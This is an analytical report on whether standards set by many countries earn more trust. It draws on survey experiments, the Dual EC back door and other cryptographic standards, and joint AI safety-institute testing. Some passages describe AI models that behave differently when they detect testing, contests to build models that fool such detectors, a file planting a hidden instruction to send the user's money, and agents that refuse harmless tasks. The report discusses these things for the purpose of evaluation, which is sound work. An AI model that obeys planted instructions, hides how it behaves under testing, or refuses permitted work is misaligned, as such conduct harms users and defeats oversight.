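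There is also reason to be cautious about small differences between surveys. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, but the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports a figure of 31% from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, against a global average of 54%. The two US figures differ by 13 points, almost as much as the EU's 16-point median lead over the United States in Pew's survey.

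None of these surveys measured trust in standards, which is different from trust in a regulator. Someone could trust the EU to regulate AI and not care whether it used an ISO standard or wrote its own. The Pew and Melbourne surveys also predate the secret American testing framework and the export controls of June 2026, which may have changed how foreigners see the United States.

### Experiments on what makes an institution trustworthy

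Experiments can separate the effect of membership from the other reasons people like or dislike an institution. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports one run in late 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Each person in the treatment groups read one favourable sentence about an international organisation, such as "all countries have an equal say" in its decisions, then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything.

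The organisations were the UN, on military conflict and on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Averaged over all three topics, the sentences had these effects:

| Sentence about the organisation | Type | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It strengthens democracy in the countries affected | Result | +0.53 |
| It responds on time | Procedure | +0.46 |
| It holds its meetings in public | Procedure | +0.43 |
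| It benefits everyone equally | Result | +0.38 |
| Its actions are effective | Result | +0.37 |
| All countries have an equal say | Procedure | +0.26 |

Equal say raised confidence, but by less than anything else. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.46, and the difference between its effect and that of effectiveness could easily be due to chance. When Dellmuth and colleagues looked at each topic separately, equal say had no statistically significant effect on confidence for any of them.

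The experiment may understate how much people care about equality. Anyone who knows that five countries can veto UN Security Council decisions has good reason to disbelieve a sentence about countries having an equal say. A single sentence is also a weak treatment compared with years of news coverage. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that people care more about equal votes than about speed or openness.

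Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, avoided the problem of existing opinions by inventing organisations. In May 2019 they surveyed 2,048 Americans and 2,044 Germans, who compared pairs of imaginary organisations and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 9. This kind of experiment is called a conjoint. It varies several features at once, at random, which lets researchers estimate the effect of each one:

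| Change to the organisation | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens have a say, instead of only powerful countries | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Information about its decisions is public, instead of confidential | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| It benefits all countries equally, instead of favouring some | +0.32 | +0.37 |
| It solves most important problems, instead of few | +0.29 | +0.39 |
| It has extensive power over members, instead of limited power | −0.22 | −0.18 |

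In this survey, procedure mattered at least as much as results. The estimates exclude a third of the American respondents and almost half of the Germans because they failed an attention check, so they reflect the views of fairly careful readers.

One version of the imaginary organisation gave all countries an equal say, which is roughly how ISO votes. But the most popular design, which Dellmuth and Tallberg assembled from their results, gave citizens a say instead. This suggests that people want influence for themselves more than for their country's delegates. SC 42 gives citizens little influence, since its members are national bodies and few of its experts come from civil society.

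Openness should be an even bigger concern for international standards bodies. ISO and IEC mostly keep committee drafts from outsiders and charge for the finished standards, whereas NIST drafted its AI Risk Management Framework in public and publishes it for free. A single country's agency can therefore be more open than a multinational committee. The American testing framework is both national and secret, so it would do worse on openness than either.

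People don't seem to mind much if their country can be outvoted in an international body. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority*, surveyed about 1,600 people each in Germany and the United States about global bodies on climate change. On average, majority voting had no significant effect on how legitimate people found a body, and neither did having its decisions take effect automatically in their country. People may react to a phrase like "extensive power" without objecting to the rules that create such power. ISO is unlikely to lose public trust just because a country can be outvoted there, especially since its standards are voluntary.

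A good process may also make people more tolerant of poor results. In three experiments about air pollution that crosses European borders, with 3,000 people each in Germany and Britain, people were less willing to accept poor results when the process was also poor. If the same holds for AI, an open and inclusive committee could publish a fairly weak standard and lose less trust than a closed one would, which would partly offset the drawbacks of compromise.

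### Who seems to be in charge

The best experimental support for the claim comes from studies of dominance by a single country. In Brazil and France, Arias and Hulvey (2024) found that Chinese leadership of the UN made people see it as less legitimate. To their surprise, American leadership did too. People seem to dislike control by any great power, which is close to what supporters of multinational standards assume. (China's own reputation improved when it led the UN, so a government may want such posts even if they damage the institution.)

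Brutger's *At What Cost?* found in a survey experiment that American liberals disliked their own country's dominance of international organisations because it made the organisations seem less fair. Companies that want their standards body to be trusted abroad, as the three planning SAFA presumably do, therefore have a reason to give foreigners real positions in it. SC 42 could also be distrusted because the United States provides its chair and runs its secretariat, although few people outside the field know this.

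People who will never read a group's rules can also judge it by its members. In *Institutional Design, Information Transmission, and Public Opinion*, Brutger and Li (2022) argue that voters can draw conclusions about a trade agreement from who has joined. An AI standard set by a group that included both the United States and China might seem neutral to a Brazilian but seem like a security risk to an American.

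These experiments are about international bodies in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment on AI governance, run in several countries. The experiment varies whether governance puts innovation or safety first, whether public authorities or companies are in charge, and whether governance is national or international. It can show whether people prefer international governance, but not how many countries they think should take part or whether they think rival countries should be included.

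The evidence modestly supports the claim that the public trusts standards more when many countries set them. People dislike organisations that one great power seems to run, and giving countries equal votes probably increases trust a little. But people often trust their own government at least as much as a multinational body. They would probably trust an international AI standard more than one set by a foreign power they dislike, but might trust it less than one set by their own country.

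### Do companies prefer international standards?

Companies' behavior reveals more than their survey answers, and economists have mostly studied that behavior through trade. Schmidt and Steingress (2022), in *No Double Standards*, tracked when countries adopted equivalent versions of the same standard and found that trade in the affected products then grew. Czubala, Shepherd and Wilson (2009) found that European textile standards reduced African exports when they didn't match ISO's, and were less of a barrier when they did.

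The African result probably has more to do with cost than with a preference for multinational standards. A factory that already meets an ISO standard can sell to Europe without changing its products, but it would save just as much if every country had copied a German standard. The same applies to the study by Schmidt and Steingress, where it mattered that two countries shared a text, whoever had written it. Governments may also harmonise standards in industries where they already expect trade to grow, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

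National standards don't always reduce trade either. Moenius (2004) found that an importing country's own standards tended to reduce trade in farm products and raw materials but increase it in manufactured goods. This may be because foreign companies can learn from a published standard what customers want, which would otherwise be expensive to find out. A clear American AI standard could help foreign developers in the same way, even if they had no part in writing it.

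Management standards allow a closer comparison, because the national and international versions shared much of their content. Britain's national standards body published BS 5750, on quality management, in 1979. ISO used it as the main basis for its ISO 9000 series in 1987, and by 2022 organisations around the world held more than a million ISO 9001 certificates. Similarly, the British information security standard BS 7799, published in 1995, led to ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005.

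A million organisations would probably not have sought certificates for a standard with "British" in its name. But trust doesn't explain all of the growth. Large buyers began to insist on certificates, European countries were merging their markets, and ISO's members promoted the standard in their own countries. Britain had written most of the text, but companies abroad evidently didn't mind once other countries had been able to change it and had endorsed it.

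For AI, the obvious comparison is between ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which cover many of the same topics. Nobody can count their users accurately. Companies with a 42001 certificate are fairly visible, but NIST's framework has no certificate, so a company can follow it without telling anyone. Many companies probably use both, and NIST has published tables that match its framework to ISO texts.

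Even a good count of the companies using each standard would be hard to interpret. A company may choose ISO/IEC 42001 because a customer wants a certificate, or NIST's framework because it costs nothing. Colorado's 2024 AI law also named both documents as suitable guides for managing risk, which gave companies there a reason to use either one regardless of what they thought of the organization that wrote it.

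Purchasing rules can spread a standard without an international committee. Wasi and colleagues give the example of the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. An American executive order and government purchasing rules made it a practical requirement for many suppliers. They recommend the same route for their AI labels but warn that dominant companies can capture a standard and use it to keep smaller companies out.

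There is good evidence that shared standards are useful to companies, but much weaker evidence that they are useful because many countries wrote them. The British examples suggest that an international label helps a standard spread, but they don't show how much it helps.

### Do governments?

Governments often cite international standards, but they have reasons to do so even if they don't trust them. Trade law gives them one reason, and another is that using an existing text saves officials the work of writing their own. Surveys of the public and trade figures cannot separate these motives from trust.

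The cases where a government had a real choice are more revealing, and in these two, a say in writing the standard wasn't enough to make it acceptable. European countries are well represented in SC 42, yet the European Commission wouldn't let its standards committee rely on international texts that didn't fit the AI Act. The EU, China and Russia had a vote at Codex but didn't accept the result on ractopamine.

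A country doesn't always need a vote on a standard to trust it. Australia based its security rules for connected devices on an ETSI standard, although it has no national vote on European Standards. Foreign governments have relied on American cryptography for decades, with one serious breach of trust. In both cases, the standards were useful and hard to replace, and experts could examine them.

The evidence is only a handful of cases, which differ in many ways besides how many countries set the standard. It suggests that governments care first about whether a standard suits their aims. The number of countries probably matters more when a government can't check the standard's content, or when it has to explain to voters why it is following somebody else's rules. Both conditions apply to tests for dangerous AI capabilities, which are hard to verify and politically sensitive. This is a guess,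 but having many countries set a standard may increase trust more for frontier AI than for baby monitors and smart speakers.

### A study that would settle it

An experiment could answer the question for the public fairly cheaply. Researchers would write one short AI testing standard and show it to people in perhaps a dozen countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya. They would randomly attribute it to the reader's own national agency, NIST, China's TC260, a group of ten allied democracies, or the international committee SC 42. Half of each group would see a version with a pass mark, and half a version without one. This would show whether SC 42's name increases trust more than the pass mark it may have to leave out.

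The sample would need to be large, because the effect is probably small. A standard rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

n ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

where n is the number of people in each group, σ is how widely their answers vary and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If answers on a 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, detecting an effect the size of equal say (0.26) takes about 1,500 people per group. With five possible authors, that is 7,500 people in each country. It would be important to use real bodies and describe them accurately, since people can't reveal how much they trust SC 42 if they are reacting to an idealised version of it.

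To measure companies' trust, researchers could ask purchasing managers to choose between suppliers whose certificates cover identical requirements but name either an international or a national standard-setter. Varying the suppliers' prices would show how much more, if anything, managers would pay for the international certificate. This is better than asking managers about trust, because they may praise an international standard that they would not pay extra for.

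There are too few government officials for an experiment of this size, but ISO and IEC's new adoption process could provide a natural experiment, because it can give one country's text an international label without changing the content. Researchers could record which governments cite the text before and after the change, and compare it with similar texts that stay national. Singapore's testing tools would allow a rougher comparison, since other countries are likely to change the text before ISO and IEC publish it. Either way, someone would have to start now to record who uses the national versions.

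## What does cryptography show about trusting one country's standards agency?

Cryptography is probably the best test of whether the world can trust one country's standards agency, because people everywhere rely on encryption standards from NIST. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A flaw in a widely used standard can expose banks, hospitals and governments all at once. Some flaws are deliberate back doors, hidden weaknesses that let whoever knows about them get past the protection.

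Foreigners have a particular reason to worry about back doors in American standards. The NSA, which has long worked with NIST, protects the US government's secrets but also spies on other countries' communications. Pacific Standard's *Government Standards Agency ‘Strongly’ Suggests Dropping Its Own Encryption Standard* quotes a 1993 government audit that found NIST followed the NSA's lead on certain cryptographic standards.

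The Data Encryption Standard (DES), from 1977, shows why secrecy is a problem even when nobody has done anything wrong. It contained tables of numbers whose design IBM and the NSA wouldn't explain, and many people suspected a back door. Around 1990, academics discovered a new kind of attack and found that the tables defended well against it. For more than a decade, outsiders had no way to tell whether the tables made DES stronger or weaker.

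### The AES contest

When DES needed replacing, NIST took the opposite approach. In September 1997 it invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher, a method of encryption, for a new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The design had to be public and free to use worldwide. *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (Jackson, 2001) reports that Edward Roback of NIST contrasted this with the "crypto escapades" of the early 1990s. He meant the Clipper chip, an unpopular NSA design that would have let the government keep copies of users' keys.

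*Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes how NIST accepted 15 candidate algorithms from 12 countries and asked the public to attack them. The entrants were among those best able to find flaws in each other's designs, and they had a motive to do so. In August 1999 NIST picked five finalists, including entries from IBM and RSA Laboratories, and asked for more attacks. It received 37 papers for the last conference and 136 sets of comments, and put them all online.

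On 2 October 2000, the American standards agency NIST announced that it had chosen Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It chose this foreign design over entries from two well-known American companies. ISO and IEC later included AES in their encryption standard, and it is now the most widely used block cipher.

A small team of NIST staff chose the cipher with a lot of discretion, and nobody outside NIST had a vote. The team considered scoring the finalists with a formula, but expected people to dispute the weights, so they relied on their overall judgement and put security first. They listened to the public on whether to pick more than one winner. The vast majority of people at the last conference wanted a single cipher, and NIST chose only one.

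The contest took 59 months from NIST's first announcement to the published standard, as long as SC 42 spent on its document about explainability. A national agency can write a standard quickly, but NIST gave up that speed to let outsiders do their work.

### Can openness replace a vote?

A vote lets a country oppose a standard it distrusts. In NIST's AES contest, a Brazilian or Chinese mathematician could exert more power than a vote gives by publishing a working attack on a candidate cipher. Other experts could check the attack, and its success wouldn't depend on who had found it. NIST could hardly have chosen a cipher that had just been publicly broken.

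This openness gives outsiders evidence of both competence and impartiality. They don't have to believe that NIST's staff are honest if hundreds of experts, some of whom would like to embarrass NIST, have tried and failed to break the cipher. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that only attempts to break cryptography with the best available tools would make people trust it more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

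Openness has limits, though. Failed attacks don't prove that a cipher is secure, because an intelligence agency may know a method that academics don't. Public criticism also doesn't help much if the standards agency can ignore it, as NIST did with a standard it published less than five years after AES.

### A generator with a back door

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so computers create them with random number generators. In June 2006 NIST published a standard containing four such generators. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC).

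Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain how it works. The generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but it is practically impossible to look at the result and work out what the number was. Each time the generator runs, it does two calculations, where x( ) means the horizontal coordinate of a point:

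output = x(sQ)

next secret number = x(sP)

Someone who sees the output can work out the point sQ, but normally this doesn't help them find sP. Now suppose that the person who chose P and Q knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can multiply the point they have seen by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives them the next secret number, so they can predict everything the generator produces from then on, including encryption keys. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities to try.

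Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knows d. To find out whether the back door would work in practice, Bernstein and other researchers replaced P and Q with points for which they did know d. They tested four software libraries that protect web connections. With 16 processors, they needed less than three seconds to break the weakest library and between one and three hours to break Microsoft's.

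### Six years of warnings

People working on the standard had doubts early on. In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the NIST standard's two authors, asked where Q came from. A colleague replied that there was a safer way to generate it, but the NSA had rejected the idea and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's output wasn't properly random. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly explained how a back door could work.

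By the end of 2007, most academic cryptographers thought Dual EC had no future. But NIST kept it in the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number or ever would. The standard let users generate their own points, but NIST's rules barred products that did so from certification. Dozens of products included the generator, and a popular toolkit from RSA Security used it by default. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default.

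NIST changed its position only after Edward Snowden leaked classified NSA documents. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that the documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported that NIST then "strongly" advised against using Dual EC and reopened the standard for public comment. NIST dropped the generator from a new draft in April 2014 and published the final version the next year. Its *Cryptographic Standards Statement* said the agency would never deliberately weaken a standard.

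NIST's advisory committee reviewed the affair in 2014 and, according to NIST, recommended hiring more cryptographers and adopting explicit rules on openness. The agency could still ask the NSA for advice, but needed enough expertise of its own to reject it. These recommendations were sensible, since Kelsey had admitted in a draft that the mathematics of Dual EC was beyond his competence.

Dual EC is a good reason to be wary of NIST, but outsiders did find the back door, and they described it 14 months after NIST published the standard. NIST acted on their finding six years later, when a leak prompted it to.

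### ISO published it first

The case doesn't make ISO look any better. Ashur and Luykx point out in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO published the same generator in November 2005, seven months before NIST did.

In 2003, JTC 1's security subcommittee, SC 27, had a draft standard on random number generators that didn't include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted, 19 approved the draft. The United States objected to the entire document and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. The committee adopted the American text as the basis for the standard. According to the *New York Times*, the NSA privately described getting the standard through as "a challenge in finesse".

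The other countries could have refused, but they probably saw no reason to, because nobody had told them about a back door and the United States was offering a more detailed text. Having many members didn't help when most of them relied on one member's expertise. The ISO standard was also behind a paywall, which made it harder for outsiders to check. Bernstein and colleagues say that people know Dual EC as a NIST standard simply because NIST's version is free.

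### ISO rejects the NSA's next ciphers

In 2013 the NSA published two more ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power. The American national body proposed them to SC 27 in autumn 2014, about a year after the Snowden leak.

This time the other countries asked more questions. The NSA had published the ciphers without a security analysis or an explanation of the design, which ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* calls a breach of normal practice. Tech Monitor reports claims that the agency also refused to explain some of the numbers used in Simon. The NSA told the committee that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit either cipher, but after Dual EC, many delegates didn't trust this assurance.

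The proposal failed to win the majority it needed in early ballots. In September 2017 Reuters reported that the opponents included experts from Germany, Japan and Israel, all countries friendly to the United States, and that the NSA had agreed to drop all but the strongest versions. The agency had also published an explanation of its design by then, but Ashur and Luykx (2018), in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, argue that the explanation left many questions unanswered. Ashur was a Belgian delegate and a leading opponent. In April 2018, after three and a half years, the committee rejected both ciphers.

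This is the best evidence from cryptography in favour of diverse membership. Delegates from other countries had the votes to stop a powerful agency from getting what it wanted. Openness also helped, because the delegates could study the ciphers and ask the NSA for the kind of explanation that academics routinely publish.

It is less clear that ISO's members were right about the ciphers. Researchers had studied Simon and Speck for years without finding a practical attack on the full versions. So ISO seems to have accepted a generator with a back door and then rejected two ciphers without one. Its members had become much less willing to trust the NSA, but they may not have become any better at finding back doors.

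The rejection also applied to only one committee. Seven months later, in November 2018, ISO published two standards, developed under a different subcommittee, SC 31, that use Simon and Speck in radio tags, the small chips that companies use to track goods. The NSA welcomed them in its *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. Someone buying the tags could easily assume that ISO's cryptography experts had approved the ciphers, when they had rejected them for general use.

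### The contest for post-quantum standards

Large quantum computers could break much of the encryption that protects the internet today. In 2016 NIST began another open contest, for "post-quantum" methods that should resist these computers. It selected four algorithms in 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*. Many of the winning designers worked in Europe.

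Researchers again did much of the testing by publicly attacking the candidates. In July 2022 NIST kept a candidate called SIKE for further study. Within weeks, two researchers in Belgium published an attack that broke it in about an hour on a single processor core.

Dual EC doesn't seem to have permanently deterred foreigners from using NIST's standards. Governments in Australia and elsewhere have urged organisations to adopt NIST's new ones, as Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* notes. The internet company Cloudflare found that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already had post-quantum protection, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

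Some countries still want their own standards. China ran a national contest that ended in 2020, and in 2025 it invited proposals from around the world for a new set of algorithms. In January 2025, South Korea picked four winners from its own contest. Three of them, like NIST's two main standards, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. South Korea no longer has to trust an American agency's choices, but a big enough advance in lattice mathematics could break both countries' standards.

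### AI starts finding attacks

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found a better attack on HAWK, which had passed two rounds of expert review as a candidate for a later NIST standard. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work of finding a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold reduction, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic announced the result on NIST's public forum, and HAWK's designers withdrew the candidate the next day. NIST took six years to act on Dual EC, though withdrawing a candidate is much easier than withdrawing a standard that products already use.

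A more general result followed on 30 November. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's two main post-quantum standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its own assessment the same day. According to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026), the panel's members come from the United States, Europe and Asia and serve in a personal capacity.

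The panel concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that, at the sizes people use, the attack would take far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. Reviewers told NPR that it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. But the panel thought the attack might improve. Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes the panel's advice that NIST should standardise more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

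On 3 December NIST said it had reviewed the research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also promised to retire older encryption sooner, but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. NIST was judging its own work, but other countries didn't have to rely on its judgment. They could read Anthropic's papers, check the proofs by computer and compare NIST's view with the panel's.

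Openness may become harder to maintain because the best tools for attacking ciphers now include AI models that outsiders can't use. On 2 December US agencies said that AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption in use today, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat. The details are still secret. Chris Peikert, a member of the panel, had already called on AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Failed attacks matter because a cipher that the best models have failed to break is probably a good one. If only American companies and agencies know about those attempts, everyone else will again have to trust them about which ciphers are good.

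### Which lessons carry over to AI?

AES suggests that a national agency can earn trust abroad without giving foreigners a vote, as long as it publishes its drafts, explains its choices and takes criticism seriously. NIST could do the same for some AI standards, for example by holding an open contest for methods of identifying when a model behaves differently because it has detected that it is being tested. Teams from any country could enter and try to build models that fool their rivals' methods.

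The safeguards on AI models are fairly similar to ciphers. Anyone with an account can try to make a chatbot give instructions it should refuse, and a successful attempt is easy to demonstrate. People could therefore learn a lot from public attacks about whether a standard for safeguards is any good.

Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are harder to open to public scrutiny than ciphers are. A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret. But a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon becomes much less useful once developers can train on it, and its questions might help someone build one. Outsiders also usually can't examine a leading model directly or use a version without its safeguards.

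Agreeing on what counts as failure is also harder for AI than for cryptography. If somebody can recover the key, American and Chinese cryptographers will agree that the cipher is broken, but no such fact settles how much dangerous capability is too much in an AI system. The AES team faced a mild version of this problem when it couldn't find a fair way to weigh speed against other qualities.

Cryptographic standards also last longer than AI tests usually do. NIST expected AES to be useful for at least 20 years, so it made sense to spend almost five years on the contest. That would be far too long for most AI tests. But AI standard-setters could copy the way cryptographers plan for failure. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) describes cryptography as designed around the possibility that it will become obsolete. The review panel recommended systems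 in which people can quickly replace one cipher with another. A regularly updated annex of tests would apply the same idea to AI.

The history of Dual EC should worry anyone who has to rely on the secret American framework for testing AI models, in which the NSA also has a central role. Outsiders could at least read the Dual EC algorithm and work out what was wrong with it, which they can't do with a classified test. Reviewers from other countries could partly make up for this, but SC 27 had many foreign members when it accepted Dual EC. Foreign reviewers' approval wouldn't mean much unless they could see how the test was made and had the power to reject it.

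## How could compliance with a shared standard be checked across borders?

Few outsiders can examine a leading AI model, whereas anyone with the right skills can attack a published cipher. A foreign government or customer usually has to rely on someone else's report that a company met a standard. Countries could therefore agree fully on a standard and still distrust each other's results.

Suppose a Brazilian hospital wants to buy a medical chatbot that a laboratory in Singapore has tested. The hospital needs to know that the test measures something relevant, that the laboratory did it properly, and that whoever approved the laboratory was competent and impartial. If Brazil's authorities already accept Singaporean approvals, the hospital doesn't have to investigate all this itself. Other industries have rules for each of these steps, many of which iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity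 Assessment* lists:

| Step | Usual rules | Progress for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements or test method | The standard itself | ISO/IEC 42001 is finished, but the international method for testing generative AI is not |
| Laboratory or auditor | ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, 17021-1 for auditors of management systems | ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI auditors |
| Accreditation body, which approves laboratories and auditors | ISO/IEC 17011 | Several countries accredit auditors for 42001 |
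| Mutual recognition between countries | Accreditation bodies inspect each other | Well established in general, less clear for 42001 |

### What accreditation covers for ISO/IEC 42001

An accreditation body reviews a certifier's records, checks its auditors' qualifications and watches some of them at work. To gain recognition abroad, the accreditation body lets a team from its counterparts in other countries inspect it in the same way. If it passes, it can join an arrangement whose members treat each other's accredited results as equivalent to their own. No world accreditor oversees these bodies, so the system depends on the peer inspections being strict.

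Two organisations used to run the global arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered laboratories and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered management systems, products and other certification. IAF ceased operations on 1 January 2026, according to its *FAQ*, and the two have merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

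National accreditation for 42001 is growing. Singapore started its programme on 17 February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*. ANAB, the American accreditation body, also has one, described in its *ISO/IEC 42001*. In March 2026 BSI (2026) announced that it was the first certifier accredited for 42001 by American, British and Dutch bodies.

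Other countries may not automatically accept these certificates. The global arrangement has levels, from general rules for certifiers down to particular standards, and an accreditation body can be recognized at one level but not the next. *International Recognition*, from the accreditation cooperation for the Americas (IAAC), lists ISO 9001 and three other management standards as examples at the most specific level, but not 42001. A foreign customer should therefore check whether the accreditor's recognition covers 42001. BSI's three accreditations suggest that customers in different countries still prefer an accreditor they know, though having several also helps BSI advertise.

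BSI has a conflict of interest because it casts Britain's vote on ISO standards and also sells certificates for meeting them. Three outside bodies inspect its certification business, which is a decent safeguard.

A 42001 certificate doesn't cover a model's behaviour. Accreditation for testing models is less developed, partly because accreditors need an agreed method against which to check laboratories. SC 42 and ISO's committee on conformity assessment are writing ISO/IEC 42007, guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI systems. OIML's *International Standards on AI* listed it as a draft open for comments until 3 November 2026.

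### What happened when governments tested the same models

Government AI safety institutes have started comparing their tests directly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Britain became coordinator when the network changed its name, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

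The network began with a pilot in late 2024 on a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Members ran it on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and discussed how differences in method affected the results, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes. Two larger exercises followed:

| | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
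|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | One large closed model and one smaller open one |
| Languages | Ten | Nine, for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking | 158 tasks on fraud and data leaks, plus separate cybersecurity tests |
| Graders | People and one AI model | People and two AI models |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise, in which Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and native speakers at the institutes graded the answers. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language was within about 10–15% of the English result for both models.

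Japan also repeated the Japanese tests, and Australia repeated the Mandarin ones, with slightly different computing setups. This was the most direct comparison between laboratories, but the summary of findings doesn't report how much their results differed. Repeated runs in English and Japanese were similar enough that the network analysed only one run per language.

The size of the gap between laboratories matters because chance alone can produce different results. Suppose a model answers 80% of all possible prompts about violent crime acceptably, and two laboratories each test it on their own random sample of 100. The standard error of each laboratory's score is

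√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. For the difference between the two scores, it is about 5.7 points, so the laboratories would disagree by more than 11 points about one time in 20. If the pass mark were 80%, the model could easily pass in one country and fail in the other even though nobody had made a mistake. The network reduced this problem by giving everyone the same prompts. But it also put them online, where developers can train on them.

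Grading was harder to standardise. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they read the same answer again. In several languages, the models gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions, which a lenient grader might count as a refusal. Answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a blunt "no", which made refusals less obvious. The institutes added a "not applicable" category during the exercise because some answers didn't fit the existing ones.

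*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes further changes they made for the agent exercise. They used two AI graders instead of one, translated the graders' instructions into the language of the task, and recorded more about the quality of each answer. They also defined passes and failures in detail. For example, if a file contained a hidden instruction to send someone the user's money, an agent passed if it ignored the instruction and failed if it obeyed. It also failed if it refused to do the user's harmless task. Without a written rule, two countries could easily disagree about how to grade that refusal.

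The participating countries didn't all have the same influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes Kenya's part in the multilingual exercise as "extractive collaboration", because Kenya graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers but didn't choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. This criticism is fair, although Kenya did write ten of the fraud tasks for the agent exercise. A bigger weakness is that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, but the United States isn't listed as a participant in either of the larger exercises and China isn't in the network.

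The network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, covering how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep good logs. Smaller groups have continued testing together. In June 2026 Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of whether agents leak data during 12 routine office tasks (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026)). This work makes results easier to compare, but members don't have to accept other members' results, and nobody inspects the institutes the way accreditation bodies inspect each other.

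### Appia's plan for common criteria

Even an accredited auditor has to decide what counts as enough evidence, and many international AI standards leave this vague. The Appia Foundation aims to fill that gap by turning international standards into testing criteria and evaluation guidelines that anyone can read. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced Appia on 17 June 2026.

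OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* explains why the company helped found Appia. An AI product often combines a model, infrastructure and an application from different companies. If all three companies used Appia's criteria, the seller of a medical chatbot could reuse the model developer's assessment and pay only for an assessment of its own part. OpenAI also hopes that shared criteria will help national institutions trust each other's work.

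Appia's founding members include Google, Microsoft, Siemens, Ericsson and Mitsubishi Electric, according to *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* (Dawson, 2026). This makes Appia more international than SAFA, the standards body that three American labs are planning. But the members Dawson names are all companies, and auditors may one day use Appia's criteria to judge many of them. Armilla is a useful exception because it is an insurer that may have to pay when a system fails, which gives it a reason to want strict criteria.

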